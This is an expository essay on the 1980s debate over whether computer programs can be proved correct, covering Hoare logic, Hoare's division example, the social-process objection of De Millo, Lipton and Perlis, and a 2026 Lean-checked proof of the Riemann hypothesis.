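# The 1980s Dispute over Whether Computer Programs Can Be Proved Correct

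## What a proof of a program is, and how the dispute unfolded

Program verification means proving mathematically that a computer program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program must achieve but not how. Computer scientists developed the method during the 1960s as an alternative to testing, in which a programmer runs the program on sample inputs and looks for wrong answers. A proof covers every input that the specification allows, not just those somebody thought to try. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1989) wrote in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* that the goal was for programmers to stop testing programs on cases and instead debug a proof, which a computer could check.

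Between 1979 and the early 1990s, computer scientists and philosophers argued in print over what a proof of a program establishes. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis doubted that anyone would come to believe proofs of programs the way mathematicians come to believe proofs of theorems. Brian Cantwell Smith held that a proof shows only that a program agrees with a model, meaning a simplified description of a machine or of part of the world, not that it will behave well in the world itself. The philosopher James Fetzer held that no proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do. Researchers in verification replied that their proofs are applied mathematics and have no worse problems than the rest of it. A twelve-line proof that C. A. R. Hoare published in 1969 illustrates the dispute.

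### Programs, specifications and triples

In such a proof, a program is a text, a sequence of commands in a programming language. The commands act on variables, named places that each hold a value. Hoare's example uses only two kinds of command, assignments and loops. An assignment such as x := f stores the value of the expression f in x. In a loop, "while B do S", the computer tests the condition B. If B is true, it carries out S and tests B again, repeating until B is false.

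A precondition is a statement about the values of the variables before the program starts, and a postcondition is a statement about their values when it finishes. Together they make up a specification. For a program S, the notation {P} S {Q} means that if P is true when S starts, and S finishes, then Q is true at that moment. For example, {x = 5} x := x + 1 {x = 6} is true. Computer scientists call such a statement a Hoare triple because Hoare introduced it in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). He wrote it as P{Q}R, where Q is the program, but the braces now generally go round the conditions.

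Hoare gave a rule for each kind of command. The rule for assignment works backwards. For Q to be true after x := f, the statement made by replacing every x in Q with f must be true before the assignment. For example, if x = 6 is to be true after x := x + 1, then x + 1 = 6 must be true before, so x must be 5. Another rule lets two successive commands count as one if the first guarantees exactly what the second requires.

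Loops are harder, because the text of a program does not show how many times a loop will run. Proofs handle this with a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and that every pass leaves true if it was true when the pass began. Such a statement is then true after any number of passes. Hoare's rule for loops adds that the loop condition, B, must be false when the loop stops. In symbols, with P as the invariant and S as the loop body, if {P and B} S {P} holds, then so does {P} while B do S {P and not B}.

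### Dividing 14 by 4

The program divides x by y by subtracting y repeatedly. Hoare chose this method because it is simple, though inefficient. The program counts the subtractions in q, the quotient, and keeps what is left in r, the remainder. All the numbers are whole and non-negative.

    r := x; q := 0;
    while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q)

The invariant is x = r + y·q, which means that what is left over, r, plus what the program has taken away, y·q, always equals the original number, x. With x = 14 and y = 4, the program runs as follows.

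| Moment | r | q | r + y·q | Is 4 ≤ r? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first pass | 14 | 0 | 14 + 0 = 14 | yes |
| After pass 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 + 4 = 14 | yes |
| After pass 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 + 8 = 14 | yes |
| After pass 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 + 12 = 14 | no, so the loop stops |

The answer is q = 3 and r = 2. So far this is only a test, one run on one pair of numbers.

The proof uses x and y in place of 14 and 4. Just before the loop, r equals x and q equals 0, so the invariant is x = x + y·0, which is true by arithmetic. If the invariant holds at the start of a pass, it must also hold at the end. The pass happens only if y ≤ r, and it changes r to r − y and q to 1 + q, so we need to show that x = (r − y) + y·(1 + q). The right-hand side multiplies out to r − y + y + y·q. The two y's cancel, leaving r + y·q, which equals x by assumption. The condition y ≤ r keeps the subtraction from giving a negative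 number, which Hoare's arithmetic does not cover. When the loop stops, y ≤ r is false, so r < y. The invariant still holds, so x = r + y·q and r < y, which is the postcondition. For any y above 0, the only q and r that satisfy it are the quotient and the remainder.

Hoare set out this proof in twelve numbered lines and gave the axiom, lemma or rule that justifies each one. He found it "excessively tedious", as he did all formal proofs, and expected general rules to shorten the work.

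### When the divisor is zero

If y is 0 and x is still 14, the condition 0 ≤ 14 is true, so the computer subtracts 0 from r, adds 1 to q and tests again. The remainder stays at 14 while q climbs to 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the loop runs forever. The invariant is true after every pass, since 14 = 14 + 0·q for any q. A real machine would eventually reach the largest number it can hold. Hoare considered three ways a machine might handle such an overflow: q could stick at the maximum, return to 0, or have no value, in which case the program never completes. The program doesn't produce an answer in any of these cases.

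Hoare's precondition was "true", which every starting state satisfies, so his theorem covers the case y = 0. The theorem is still correct, because it is only about runs that finish, and the program never finishes when y = 0. No finishing run could meet the postcondition in that case, since it would require a remainder smaller than 0.

A proof of this kind establishes partial correctness, meaning that if the program starts in a state that satisfies the precondition, and if it finishes, the postcondition holds. Total correctness also requires that the program finish from every such state. A program that only loops forever is partially correct with respect to every specification, because it never finishes. Hoare acknowledged this limitation. He called the property his rules establish "conditional" correctness and thought that, apart from ruling out infinite loops, it was probably better to prove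 only that and rely on the machine to give a warning if it ran out of storage or time.

Proving total correctness takes a stricter precondition and an extra argument. Filliâtre's *Euclidean division* gives a modern version of the same program for Why3, a verification tool. This version requires the divisor to be greater than 0 and the remainder to get smaller on every pass. In the run above, the remainder goes 14, 10, 6, 2. A whole number that cannot drop below 0 cannot keep falling forever, so the loop must end. If the divisor were 0, the remainder would not change and the argument would fail.

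Both proofs contain only numbers, which obey axioms such as x + 0 = x, variables, and rules that fix what an assignment, a sequence and a loop do. They don't include the chip, the compiler (the program that translates the text into instructions for a particular machine), the person who supplies x and y, or the reason for wanting the answer. If a pharmacy uses the program to spread 14 tablets over 4 days when the doctor ordered 5, the patient gets the wrong dose, but the theorem is still true. Hoare himself wrote that a proof's usefulness depends on the implementation obeying the axioms and the specification capturing what the user intends.

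Even in arithmetic, a specification can omit part of what the programmer intended. Hoare described his postcondition for the division program as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. For a positive y, a program that set x, q and r to 0 would also satisfy it, because the formula compares the final values with one another and does not require x to keep its initial value.

### Early proofs, 1949 to 1969

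Alan Turing had worked out a proof of this sort twenty years earlier. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, reproduces the talk Turing gave at Cambridge in June 1949 on a routine that computes factorials using only addition. Turing asked the programmer to write down assertions about the states the machine can reach, so that somebody else could check them one by one, and to name a quantity that keeps decreasing until the machine stops. McCarthy's papers of the early 1960s dealt with recursive programs, which call themselves, and proposed that a computer should check the proofs. In 1967 Robert Floyd rediscovered Turing's idea and attached assertions to the arrows of a flowchart. One of his examples was division by a positive number through repeated subtraction, with a proof that the program halts. Two years later, Hoare applied the method to program texts.

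### Defence money and the search for secure computers

A footnote in Floyd's paper acknowledges support from ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and military interest grew over the following decade. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, wrote a history of computers and proof, *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), based partly on dozens of interviews, according to Brian Hayes's review in *American Scientist* (2002). *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, by MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), covers the military side in detail.

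Worry about computer security began with time-sharing, which in the 1960s let several people use one computer at once from separate terminals. Secret and unclassified data were now held in the same memory. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's communications and breaks foreign codes, told a conference that the programs of other users "must be considered to be hostile". Five years later a panel under the consultant James Anderson reported that no existing system could safely hold material for users with different clearances, and that the resulting inefficiency cost the Air Force $100 million a year. Whenever a team had tried to get round an existing system's security controls, it had succeeded.

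This explains why proof appealed to security agencies more than to most other buyers of software. Testing works tolerably well for ordinary users, who mostly run a program on ordinary inputs. But an attacker looks for the case that nobody tested, and an operating system has far too many cases to test them all. Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who commissioned the Anderson panel, saw that a system might survive a mock attack only because the attackers were unimaginative. He proposed to gather everything that mattered for security into a small "kernel", define security mathematically, and verify that the kernel conformed to the definition. The definition that prevailed, by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, forbids a program to read files above its clearance or to copy what it has read into files of a lower classification.

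The Air Force paid for Bell and LaPadula's work. Agencies responsible for secure computing gave SRI International, a research institute in California, a series of grants in the 1970s. The NSA funded researchers on condition that they not name it. In 1978 the Defense Department launched a Computer Security Initiative. Its head, Stephen Walker, made verification the initiative's main line of technical development.

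Progress was slow. SRI started on a Provably Secure Operating System in 1973 and produced a 400-page formal specification, but suggested in its 1980 report that the initials might stand for a "potentially secure" one. On one completed project, trained specialists verified between two and six lines of program a day. The Defense Department, verification's most demanding customer, allowed for this difficulty in its criteria for secure systems, known in the field as the Orange Book. The final draft circulated in 1983, while the dispute was under way. For the highest class, it required a demonstration that a system's design satisfied the definition of security, but not a proof, in Hoare's sense, that the program followed the design.

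### The dispute in print, 1977 to 1993

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis first presented their objection at a symposium on programming languages in 1977. The version that most people read, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, appeared in May 1979 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American society for computing. It too acknowledged military funding, from the US Army Research Office. The magazine later printed a batch of letters as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, with a note that the three had submitted the paper as early as April 1977. Forty years later, in *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) admitted to mixed feelings about the paper but stood by its main point, that a proof has to explain as well as check.

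Smith's "Limits of Correctness in Computers" followed in 1985, as a report from a research centre at Stanford and in a journal on computers and society. By then software had begun to control machines that could kill people. Hamilton's (2002) chronology *Unrefined Sources and Materials on Trustworthy Computing*, which builds on one by MacKenzie, dates the first clear deaths from a software error to 1986, when a radiation therapy machine gave patients overdoses. The first airliner with computerised flight controls entered service in 1988.

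In September of that year *Communications* published Fetzer's *Program verification: the very idea* (1988), and the argument turned bitter. In March 1989 ten computer scientists, including some of the best known in verification, attacked the article and the editors who had accepted it. Their letter, *Editorial Process Verification* by Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989), called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer, answering in the same issue, compared the signatories to religious zealots. The editor in chief, Peter Denning, replied that four well-known computer scientists had reviewed the manuscript and that it had been revised four times.

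The same issue carried five more letters, on the substance of the article, and others followed in April and July. *Can Programs Be Verified?* (Rapaport, 2012) lists the whole exchange and the longer pieces that grew out of it. In 1989, Avra Cohn, who had worked on verifying a microprocessor, wrote about what proof means for hardware, and the logician Jon Barwise took up the controversy in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. McCarthy drafted his own answer that September, calling the two quarrels the "flaps" of 1979 and 1988. Fetzer and the philosopher Timothy Colburn returned to the question in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 1991.

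Two years later Colburn, Fetzer and Terry Rankin edited an anthology, *Program Verification: Fundamental Issues in Computer Science*. It reprints the founding papers by McCarthy, Floyd and Hoare together with the attacks by De Millo and his co-authors, Smith and Fetzer. In *Towards a Unified Theory of Implementation*, the philosopher of computing Wiggershaus still directs readers to the anthology for the texts of the debate and to MacKenzie for a critical assessment.

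## The view that programming is a deductive science

The critics of the 1980s were answering a claim in the first sentence of Hoare's 1969 paper. Hoare wrote that programming is "an exact science" in that a person can, in principle, work out every property of a program, and every consequence of running it in a given environment, from the program's text "by means of purely deductive reasoning". In deductive reasoning, the conclusions must be true if the premises are. Hoare's premises were his axioms for arithmetic and his rules for assignments and loops.

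The claim is more reasonable than it sounds, because people invent programming languages. A physicist has to discover how matter behaves, but a language designer can decide what each command does. Hoare proposed to make the axioms and rules the final authority on what a language means, and to require anyone who built a compiler or machine for the language to satisfy them. A failed prediction would then be the fault of the compiler or the machine, not the axioms, whereas in physics it would cast doubt on the theory. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalled that his model had been Euclid, whose axioms turned land measurement into a formal science.

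### The case for proof over testing

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the best-known reason for wanting proofs when he said that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. If x and y are each 32 binary digits long, Hoare's division program can receive about 18 billion billion different pairs. At a billion pairs a second, a tester would need more than 500 years to try them all. A tester who tries only a million pairs needs some reason to think that the untried pairs behave like the tried ones. The only conclusive reason would come from studying the program's text, and a proof starts from that text.

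Dijkstra also thought that proof could help people write programs. He wanted programmers to derive a program from its specification instead of writing it first and looking for a proof afterwards. For example, a program that divides x by y must find q and r such that x = r + y·q and r < y. Setting r to x and q to 0 makes the equation true, but r may still be too large, so the program needs a loop that brings r below y while keeping the equation true. Subtracting y from r lowers r + y·q by y, and adding 1 to q raises it by y again. This completes the program, and the programmer has already proved it correct, apart from showing that the loop ends. In *On the Interplay Between Mathematics and Programming*, Dijkstra called programming "one of the hardest branches of applied mathematics", and one of the hardest branches of engineering too.

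In *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs*, McCarthy (1985) returned to a case he had first made in the early 1960s. A program, he wrote, is "a mathematical object, and its properties are mathematical facts". Checking a program by trying examples is therefore like checking a theorem by substituting numbers, and McCarthy called the practice "a mathematical disgrace". Mathematicians have good reason to distrust it, since the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every integer n from 0 to 39 but gives 1,681, or 41 × 41, when n is 40.

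If the computer rejects a proof under McCarthy's scheme, the program may be wrong, or only the proof may be. The programmer fixes whichever is at fault and tries again. This is still a kind of debugging, but it can end with a proof that the program is correct, whereas no feasible number of successful runs can establish that, except in a few unimportant cases. Suppose a programmer tries to prove that the division program always finishes. The proof must show that r falls on every pass, and r − y is smaller than r only if y is above 0. The attempt fails at that step, so the programmer learns which condition is missing, even if nobody would have thought to test the program with a divisor of 0.

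The view still has adherents. Meyer and Weber (2025) develop programming as a mathematical theory in *Meanings as programs*, subtitled "Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics". They checked all their theorems with Isabelle, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a formal proof).

### The words missing from Hoare's sentence

In his 1989 article on the controversy, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Barwise quoted Hoare's first sentence to show what was at issue, but left out the words "in any given environment" without an ellipsis. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, pointed this out in a letter that Barwise printed in February 1990. Dudley noted that programmers usually write in a language such as Fortran or C and rely on a compiler and an operating system to run the program. He took this software, together with the hardware, to be the environment that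 Hoare meant.

Barwise admitted that he had copied the sentence from Fetzer's 1988 article without checking the original. Fetzer told him that earlier drafts had marked the omission with an ellipsis, which had somehow disappeared.

But Barwise didn't think that restoring the phrase would settle anything, since computer scientists use "environment" in two senses. It can mean the physical setting in which a computer runs the program, or an abstract mathematical model of that setting. If Hoare meant the physical setting, Barwise wrote, then Fetzer's argument applies and nobody can prove a program correct. If he meant the model, proof is possible, but it is only as useful as the model is accurate. Barwise did not think it important which sense Hoare meant, and wondered whether Hoare himself had been clear about the distinction.

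Elsewhere in the 1969 paper, Hoare wrote a separate axiom for each of three ways of handling overflow. On a machine whose largest number is 3, adding 1 to 3 may give 3, 0 or no result, depending on the axiom. The program is the same in all three cases, so its text alone can't determine the result. Hoare noted that what a programmer deduces from one of these axioms need not hold on a machine that doesn't satisfy it. He added that a programmer who relies on such an axiom must list it among the preconditions for using the program.

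The premises of Hoare's proofs therefore include axioms that describe the environment. This is Barwise's second sense. Whether an actual machine satisfies those axioms is a separate question. Hoare thought that people might prove this too, starting from axioms for the logical properties of the hardware circuits. Once they had established the correctness of the program, the compiler and the hardware "with mathematical certainty", he wrote, they could predict the program's results "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

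### How much Hoare and McCarthy claimed

Hoare's first sentence has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, deduction can establish what a physical machine will do when it runs a program. On the weak reading, deduction can establish only what follows from the stated rules, and showing that a particular machine obeys them requires another kind of evidence.

Most of the 1969 paper supports the weak reading, because Hoare attached a condition to nearly every result. He expected people to prove that most of these conditions held, leaving only the physical ones. In practice, that brings the weak reading close to the strong one, but they remain distinct because a proof about circuits also begins from a description of circuits. However, the phrase "all the consequences of executing it" in the first sentence refers to running a program, and a reader who stopped there could fairly take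 Hoare to be promising certainty about machines.

Hoare's later writing for wider audiences has the same mixture. *Sorcery or Science* (1984) describes a large software project of the future. The chief programmer agrees a mathematical specification with the client and proves that the components will work together if each meets its own specification. Each programmer proves a piece of code, and a highly paid checker signs off both the code and the proof. The finished system passes the builders' tests and then a secret set of the client's own. "Nothing can possibly ever go wrong", Hoare wrote, but he immediately corrected this to "hardly ever". He also compared the certainty of a proved program to an engineer's assurance that a bridge will not fall down. Engineers reach that high standard by measuring and testing materials as well as by calculating.

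Tony Hoare used the boldest wording when he called mathematical proof "technically, a completely reliable method" of ensuring that programs are correct. In the same sentence, he limited when the method could be effective. henry (1986), in *Mathematical checking of programs (quoting Tony Hoare)*, quoted the remark on an online forum on computer risks in order to quibble with it. Even Hoare's wording fits the weak reading if "correct" means only that the program meets its specification, but people who worry about aircraft and reactors usually mean more than that.

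Fetzer and Barwise both also quoted Hoare's *Mathematics of Programming*, which the magazine *Byte* published in August 1986 and the 1993 anthology reprinted. Hoare wrote there that computers are "mathematical machines", that programs are mathematical expressions, and that a programmer can derive a program from its specification much as one solves a differential equation. Dudley pointed out in a letter that Hoare had continued with a "HOWEVER" in capitals. Hoare called these claims "general philosophical and moral principles", but wrote that "all the actual evidence is against them" and that neither computers nor programs, languages or programmers were really as he had described. Dudley concluded that Hoare was talking about how people should program in future. The passage states an ideal for the profession and can't support the strong reading, because Hoare denied in it that existing computers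 fit the description.

McCarthy's statement that a program is a mathematical object requires only the weak reading, since it is about the program and not any run of it. His practical proposal to replace test cases with a proof requires more, because a programmer who follows it is trusting the compiler, the chip and the specification, none of which the proof covers. Hoare's imaginary project of 1984 still included two rounds of tests.

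### Reliable software without proofs

Twelve years later, in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) had to explain why software worked as well as it did when hardly anyone had proved any of it correct. He recalled that in the 1970s it had been reasonable to expect errors to limit the size of programs. By crude estimates, professionals delivered between one and ten errors in every thousand lines, and any one of them could in principle disrupt a whole system. Yet telephone exchanges were running continuously on tens of millions of lines of code, which engineers updated thousands of times a year. Hoare also cited MacKenzie's analysis of several thousand deaths that investigators had reliably attributed to dependence on computers. Software errors accounted for only about ten of them, mostly through wrong doses in radiation treatment.

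He attributed part of the improvement to ordinary good management. Companies had learned to study what the customer needed before writing code, and to make designers defend their decisions to colleagues at every stage. Designers who failed to convince them had to revise the design and present it again.

Testing had also done far more than Hoare expected. He did not dispute Dijkstra's argument, but he thought it missed the purpose of good tests. A factory tests its products to check the production line, and if a product fails, the engineers look for the cause in the line. Similarly, if a program passes severe tests the first time, its programmers are unlikely to have been careless in the parts that the tests did not reach. This is an inference from past success to future success, so it can give confidence but not certainty. In his 2009 retrospective, Hoare wrote that tests "test the programmer,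 not the program", and that setting proof against testing had been his "basic mistake".

Fixing bugs as they turned up also worked surprisingly well. Hoare compared bugs to two kinds of mosquito, a vicious kind that bites at once and a gentle kind that hardly ever bites. Users run even a general-purpose program in a few stereotyped ways, so they soon meet the vicious bugs, and programmers remove those but leave the gentle ones in place. If customers find a hundred new errors a year in a mature system, and each would recur only once in five thousand years, the system must contain about half a million such errors. Removing a fifth of them at a hundred repairs a year would take a thousand years. Hoare thought both customer and supplier were better off leaving them alone. He presented the existence of two populations of bugs as a conjecture and asked researchers to check it against real error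 records.

The estimate also assumes that people come across rare errors by chance, but attackers search for them. Hoare had long heard predictions that a fatal accident would persuade industry to adopt verification. In 2009 he reported that hackers had persuaded it instead, by exploiting flaws that no reasonable testing could remove.

Engineers had also built in protection against their own mistakes. They wrote code to handle situations that should never arise, and programs that searched a system's tables for suspicious entries and reset them to safe values. Such checks had lengthened the average time between crashes of one kind of system from hours to months. They suit a telephone exchange, where an occasional lost call is acceptable, but Hoare would not have recommended them for air traffic control. Hoare's paper uses the word "operator" only in the phrase "operator error", and a blog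 post that borrows its title, *How did software get so reliable without proof?* (2020), adds a cause he overlooked, the people who keep these systems running.

Research on proof had still made a difference, mainly by changing how people write programs. Most programmers once relied heavily on jumps, commands that send the computer to another place in the text. Proofs are much easier for programs built from plain loops and choices instead. According to Hoare, a theorem showing that programmers could carry out any task without jumps persuaded senior managers at IBM to do without them. Types are another example. A programmer declares what range of values a variable may take, and the compiler checks from the text alone that the variable's value always stays within that range. This is the kind of deduction Hoare described in 1969, applied to one modest property at a time, and programmers who have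 never written a proof depend on it.

He now advised researchers to limit full proofs to the most critical parts of large systems, such as the code that keeps simultaneous processes from interfering with one another or restores service after a partial failure. Errors there depend on timing and can escape every test for years before they cause a failure that costs millions. He thought an expert might by now "occasionally" catch one in advance, and that publishing such a catch would be a major milestone.

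## The objection that program proofs are not believed the way mathematical proofs are

Seventeen years before Hoare asked how software had become reliable without proof, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs of programs would not help much because nobody would believe them. They accepted that programming resembles mathematics, but they thought that people who wanted to verify programs misunderstood how mathematicians work.

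### How mathematicians come to trust a theorem

Verification is meant to make people more confident that a program works, so De Millo and colleagues began with how mathematicians become confident of a theorem. Bertrand Russell showed in *Principia Mathematica* that a mathematician could, in principle, write out every formal step from the axioms, but in three huge volumes he got no further than the elementary facts of arithmetic. Working mathematicians instead write informal arguments that leave out most of the steps.

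Mathematical proofs are often wrong. In 1879 Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. In 1945 Rademacher thought he had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and *Time* magazine announced it. Later, an American and a Japanese group reached contradictory results about the same object in topology. They exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group reconsidered its proof only after a third group confirmed the American result.

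De Millo and his co-authors concluded that mathematicians rely on one another, not on formal logic, to correct their errors. A mathematician who finds a proof explains it to a colleague at a blackboard. If the colleague is interested, a draft circulates, then referees read it, and then journal readers do. People who believe the result put it in their own terms, look for other proofs, generalise it and use it in their own work. Confidence grows each time the result survives this scrutiny. When Paul Cohen introduced a method called forcing into set theory in 1964, hardly anyone understood it. Other logicians then recast it in algebraic terms and found new uses for it. De Millo and his co-authors reported that by 1977 half the papers in a random sample from the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* depended on it.

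Few theorems get this much attention. Mathematicians publish about 200,000 a year, according to an estimate the three quoted, and nobody can study more than a tiny fraction of them. People choose theorems that are simple to state and look interesting.

### Why nobody would read a proof of a program

A proof of a program would fail this first test. It is long but shallow, a chain of substitutions that somebody could check with simple algebra. De Millo and his co-authors imagined a programmer with a 20,000-line proof of a 300-line program. Nobody would sketch such a proof on a napkin or run into a friend's office with it. If nobody reads it, nobody will restate, generalise or borrow from it. People must therefore believe it "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all".

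The argument has two premises: people gain confidence in a proof only when a community reads and reworks it, and no community will do this for proofs of programs. It follows that such proofs cannot make anyone more confident in the programs. The three thought this was true even of air traffic control and missile systems, where almost any expense might be worthwhile.

Their 1977 version included the story of a fast text-search method that Jim Morris had written for Berkeley's text editor and proved correct. A systems programmer who did not understand the method later replaced it with a much slower one. In the introduction to that version, the three still hoped that social mechanisms could make verification more like real mathematics, but in 1979 they wrote that no comparable process could take place.

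### Replies from Dijkstra, Lamport and Maurer

Edsger Dijkstra had already answered the conference version in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages* (1977). He agreed that mathematicians depend on communication and that long formal proofs are unconvincing, but he denied that proofs of programs had to be long. He thought the ratio of about 66 lines of proof to each line of program was a caricature. He argued that researchers were exchanging better proofs, and that a good formal treatment was the most concise way to express what a person had understood. He also rejected the conclusion outright, because he knew of cases in which a proof had dramatically increased people's confidence in a program.

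Leslie Lamport, then at SRI, questioned the other premise in one of the letters that *Communications* printed in November 1979 as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. He wrote that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that no election can decide which. He then applied the paper's standard to programmers, arguing that if mathematicians have to convince one another, people who publish programs should too. Yet the association's policy on published programs, printed in the same issue as the paper, set rules for indentation and Fortran dialects but did not require any demonstration of correctness.

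Lamport was writing about what makes a theorem correct, and De Millo and his co-authors about what makes people believe it, so both could be right. Fetzer later accused the three of confusing proofs with sketches of proofs, a version of Lamport's complaint.

W. D. Maurer of George Washington University wrote the longest letter, replying to seventeen points. To show that people do get excited about verifications, he described an eleven-line program that sorts 100 numbers. The program compares the number at position I with the next one. If the two are in order, it moves one place forward. If not, it swaps them and moves one place back, or forward if it is already at the start. A colleague could not work out how to prove that the program ever stops. Such a proof needs a quantity that keeps falling, like the remainder in the division program. The distance from I to the end of the list does not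 work, because I moves both ways.

Maurer was a mile down the motorway when he thought of counting all the pairs of numbers that are out of order, whether or not they are neighbours. Call this count U. Swapping two neighbours that are out of order lowers U by exactly 1, and nothing else in the program changes it. The quantity that always falls is 2U − I + 99:

- If there is no swap, I goes up by 1, so the quantity falls by 1.
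- If there is a swap and a step back, 2U falls by 2 and I falls by 1, so the quantity again falls by 1.
- If there is a swap at the start, 2U falls by 2 and I goes up by 1, so the quantity falls by 3.

For three numbers, the 99 becomes 2. Starting from the list 3, 1, 2, the quantity goes 5, 2, 1, 0. Maurer turned round and drove back to tell his colleague.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis replied that Maurer's story supported their argument. He could mull over the sorting program, they said, because it was compact, clean and interesting, and they asked whether he would do the same for a report writer in an accounting package. They had never denied that people read proofs of algorithms, and said that Lamport and Maurer had confused algorithms with programs. This is a fair answer to the story, but it narrows the objection from program proofs in general to proofs of the large, dull programs that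 make up most working software.

### Leaving the reading to a machine

Maurer's better reply was that nobody needs to read the formal proof. Programmers once translated their programs into machine instructions by hand, and objected when compilers took over. Now people trust the compiler and don't read the instructions it produces. Maurer hoped they would come to trust proof checkers too. He calculated that a computer running a million instructions a second could check all 1,907 pages of *Principia Mathematica* in less than two hours, if each line took 100,000 instructions.

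De Millo and his co-authors said that fully automatic verification was out of the question. They cited Albert Meyer's result that a computer able to decide the truth of every statement up to a thousand binary digits long in a simple mathematical theory would have to fill the observable universe, even if its parts were the size of a proton. Maurer answered that a method can fail on some programs and still work on others. Dijkstra said much the same about theorems, and thought the mathematician's job was to find those with short proofs. Meyer's computer would also have to settle each statement unaided, whereas a proof checker only has to follow a proof that somebody has already found.

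Thirty years later, *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) described theorems that proof assistants had checked, including the four-colour theorem, which Kempe had failed to prove, and a theorem about the distribution of prime numbers. These and similar proofs were between 30,000 and 75,000 lines long. Their length was manageable because a checker can reuse lemmas it has already checked instead of reducing every step to the axioms.

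Following a suggestion of MacKenzie's, the three separated two jobs that a proof has always done. It certifies that a statement is true, and it explains why. They proposed to leave the certificate to the computer and the explanation to people. De Millo and his co-authors had treated the two as inseparable, which is why they thought an unreadable proof was worthless. (Barwise had yet another view, that a formal proof is a mathematical model of a real one.)

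Some mathematicians already needed a certificate that a proof was correct, separate from the judgment of reviewers. Thomas Hales used a large amount of computation to prove the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres. After three years, the reviewers for a leading journal believed the proof but could not check it completely. Hales then set out to have a proof assistant check it.

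Lipton discussed this case in 2019. Hales had got his formal proof, but Lipton was far more struck by the response to Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres in eight dimensions. Several people understood her proof within days, and within a week it had led to a solution in twenty-four dimensions. Lipton argued that a great proof helps people prove other things.

That is a good reason for mathematicians to want explanations. The reason is weaker for programs, since an aircraft passenger mainly needs the flight software to be correct. But the programmer who has to change that software next year also needs to know why it works, as Morris's search method shows.

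### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the problem that Rademacher thought he had solved in 1945. Alpöge works at the AI company Anthropic and found the proof with its AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and states that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from some trivial ones. Maier (2026) pointed out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper. Alpöge published only 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof assistant. Torres (2026) reported in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages at one a minute, forty hours a week, would take two years.

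The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, announced the next day that they had "full confidence" in this proof, whereas the argument by De Millo and his co-authors implies that mathematicians could accept it only on faith, if at all. The maintainers gave their reasons in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), under four headings that match questions Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release.

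The first question was whether the formal statement is really the Riemann hypothesis. Lean can't settle this, because if the library defined the zeta function wrongly, Lean could accept a valid proof of some other statement. But the statement was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and in number theory had examined it carefully.

They also had to make sure that the code compiled, that it proved this statement and not a similar one, and that the checker was sound. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file. Volunteers put the statement in a short separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it. Several checkers then went through the proof, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

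Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. Adding a false axiom can make Lean accept almost anything, so Rubinstein searched all 175,187 files for unproved assumptions. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second program, written independently of Lean's own checker, checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems and found no errors.

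In one of the 1979 letters, Harvey Abramson asked why anyone should believe a verifier, even one that had verified itself. He saw an endless series of verifiers, each needing another to check it. The Lean community could rely instead on several checkers written by different people. A bug in one checker could let a false step through, but the checkers are unlikely to all make the same mistake about the same step.

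This is strong evidence against the premise that people can become confident of a proof only by reading and reworking it. There was still a social process, in which dozens of people repeated one another's checks and published the results, but they examined the statement and the software, which people can inspect, rather than 17 million lines of argument. Readable proofs had no obvious advantage that week either. Torres reports that a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared at about the same time, and that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

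The certificate does not explain why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of AI models, but the 22 November version still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, thought it would take years to extract the ideas. De Millo and his co-authors were right that mathematicians want to understand a proof as well as know that it is valid.

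On 25 November a version of only 76,000 lines appeared, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that too. The three critics had doubted that anyone would ever refine a formal proof. The new version is about as long as the largest proof that Asperti and his co-authors had listed in 2009.

### Large programs and changing ones

De Millo and his co-authors thought the best defence of verification was the argument from scaling up. According to this argument, people read proofs of small algorithms, and a large system consists of small algorithms, so its proof would be the sum of many readable ones. The three agreed that people read proofs of small algorithms but denied that large systems consist of such algorithms. By one estimate, more than half the code in a working system handled error messages and communication with users. Specifications could be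 as big as the systems themselves. The payroll program for the French railways had to handle more than 3,000 rates of pay, including one for going uphill and another for going downhill.

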